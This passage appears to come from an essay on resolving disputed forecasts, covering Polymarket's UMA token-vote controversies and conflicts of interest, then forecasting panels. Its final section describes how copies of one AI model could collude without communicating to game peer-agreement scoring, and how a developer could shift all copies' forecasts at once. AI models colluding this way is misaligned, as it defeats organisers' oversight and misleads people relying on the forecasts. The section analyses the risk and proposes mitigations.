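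In March 2025, Polymarket had a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. Nobody had signed a deal, but the market resolved to "yes". Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* says $7 million was involved and blames a large token owner. According to CryptoNewz (2025), one "yes" voter held about 1.3 million tokens, making them one of the five largest voters. UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack and said the system had worked as it should.

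According to CryptoNewz, Polymarket acknowledged that the market had resolved too soon but said this was not a "market failure" that would justify refunds. It promised clearer rules and asked users for suggestions.

*SoK* found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest more than 65%, enough to decide a result. Buying influence could also be cheap compared with the bets. In a 2025 dispute about whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* put trading at $242 million, while all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million. Less than $242 million was at risk, because trading volume counts the same money each time it changes hands.

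A Wall Street Journal analysis later linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. The analysis found that at least one voter had money on the result in about one in five disputes. Barron's (2026), however, found such voters in 36 of 50 randomly sampled disputes, and in all 36 they voted for the side they had bet on.

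These figures show conflicts of interest, but they don't prove that anyone lied. Someone who thinks the answer is "no" will bet on "no" and vote for it. Polymarket told Barron's that the system discourages dishonesty because voters lose tokens for incorrect votes. But UMA counts a vote as incorrect when it disagrees with the majority, so the penalty offers little protection once a coalition controls most of the votes.

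Some evidence also suggests that bettors have tried to coordinate with voters. DL News saw chat logs in which a token owner said prominent bettors often asked for votes that matched their bets. Two bettors denied sending such messages, and UMA's Lambur said the team knew of no direct approaches to individual voters.

In June 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that another dispute, over the meaning of a "permanent" peace, would go to a vote in which nine token owners held half the voting power.

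A forecasting panel can avoid some of these weaknesses. Its organisers know who the members are, can give each one equal weight and can exclude people with bets or shares. A coalition would have to recruit panellists, which is harder than buying tokens. But a false answer from a panel would be much harder to expose than one from Polymarket's voters, who mostly decided about public events that anyone could read about. After a pause, nobody can look up whether the disaster would have happened without it.

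### Copies of one AI model

The usual defences assume that colluders have to communicate. Copies of the same AI model can agree without communicating, because they have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Jurca and Faltings imagine reviewers who coordinate by reading on a public blog which false answer pays best. Copies that try to maximise their payments could each work out that answer independently, so the organisers would have no message to intercept.

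This matters for Abaluck's proposal to use a set of AI forecasting models. Suppose six of ten models are copies, and the organisers split the ten into two teams of five. Any split puts three or more copies on at least one team, so the copies will set that team's median. If the copies all overlook a danger, they will score well for agreeing with each other, while a different model that notices the danger may be penalised.

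The copies may not have any stake in the pause, but their developer does. The developer could shift all six forecasts at once by changing the copies' instructions, without side payments or the risk that one copy will break the agreement. This is close to Jurca and Faltings's case of one person with several accounts.

The organisers could combine the copies' forecasts into a single report and give it one vote. They could also score each model only against models from other developers, although that wouldn't help with blind spots that all the models share.
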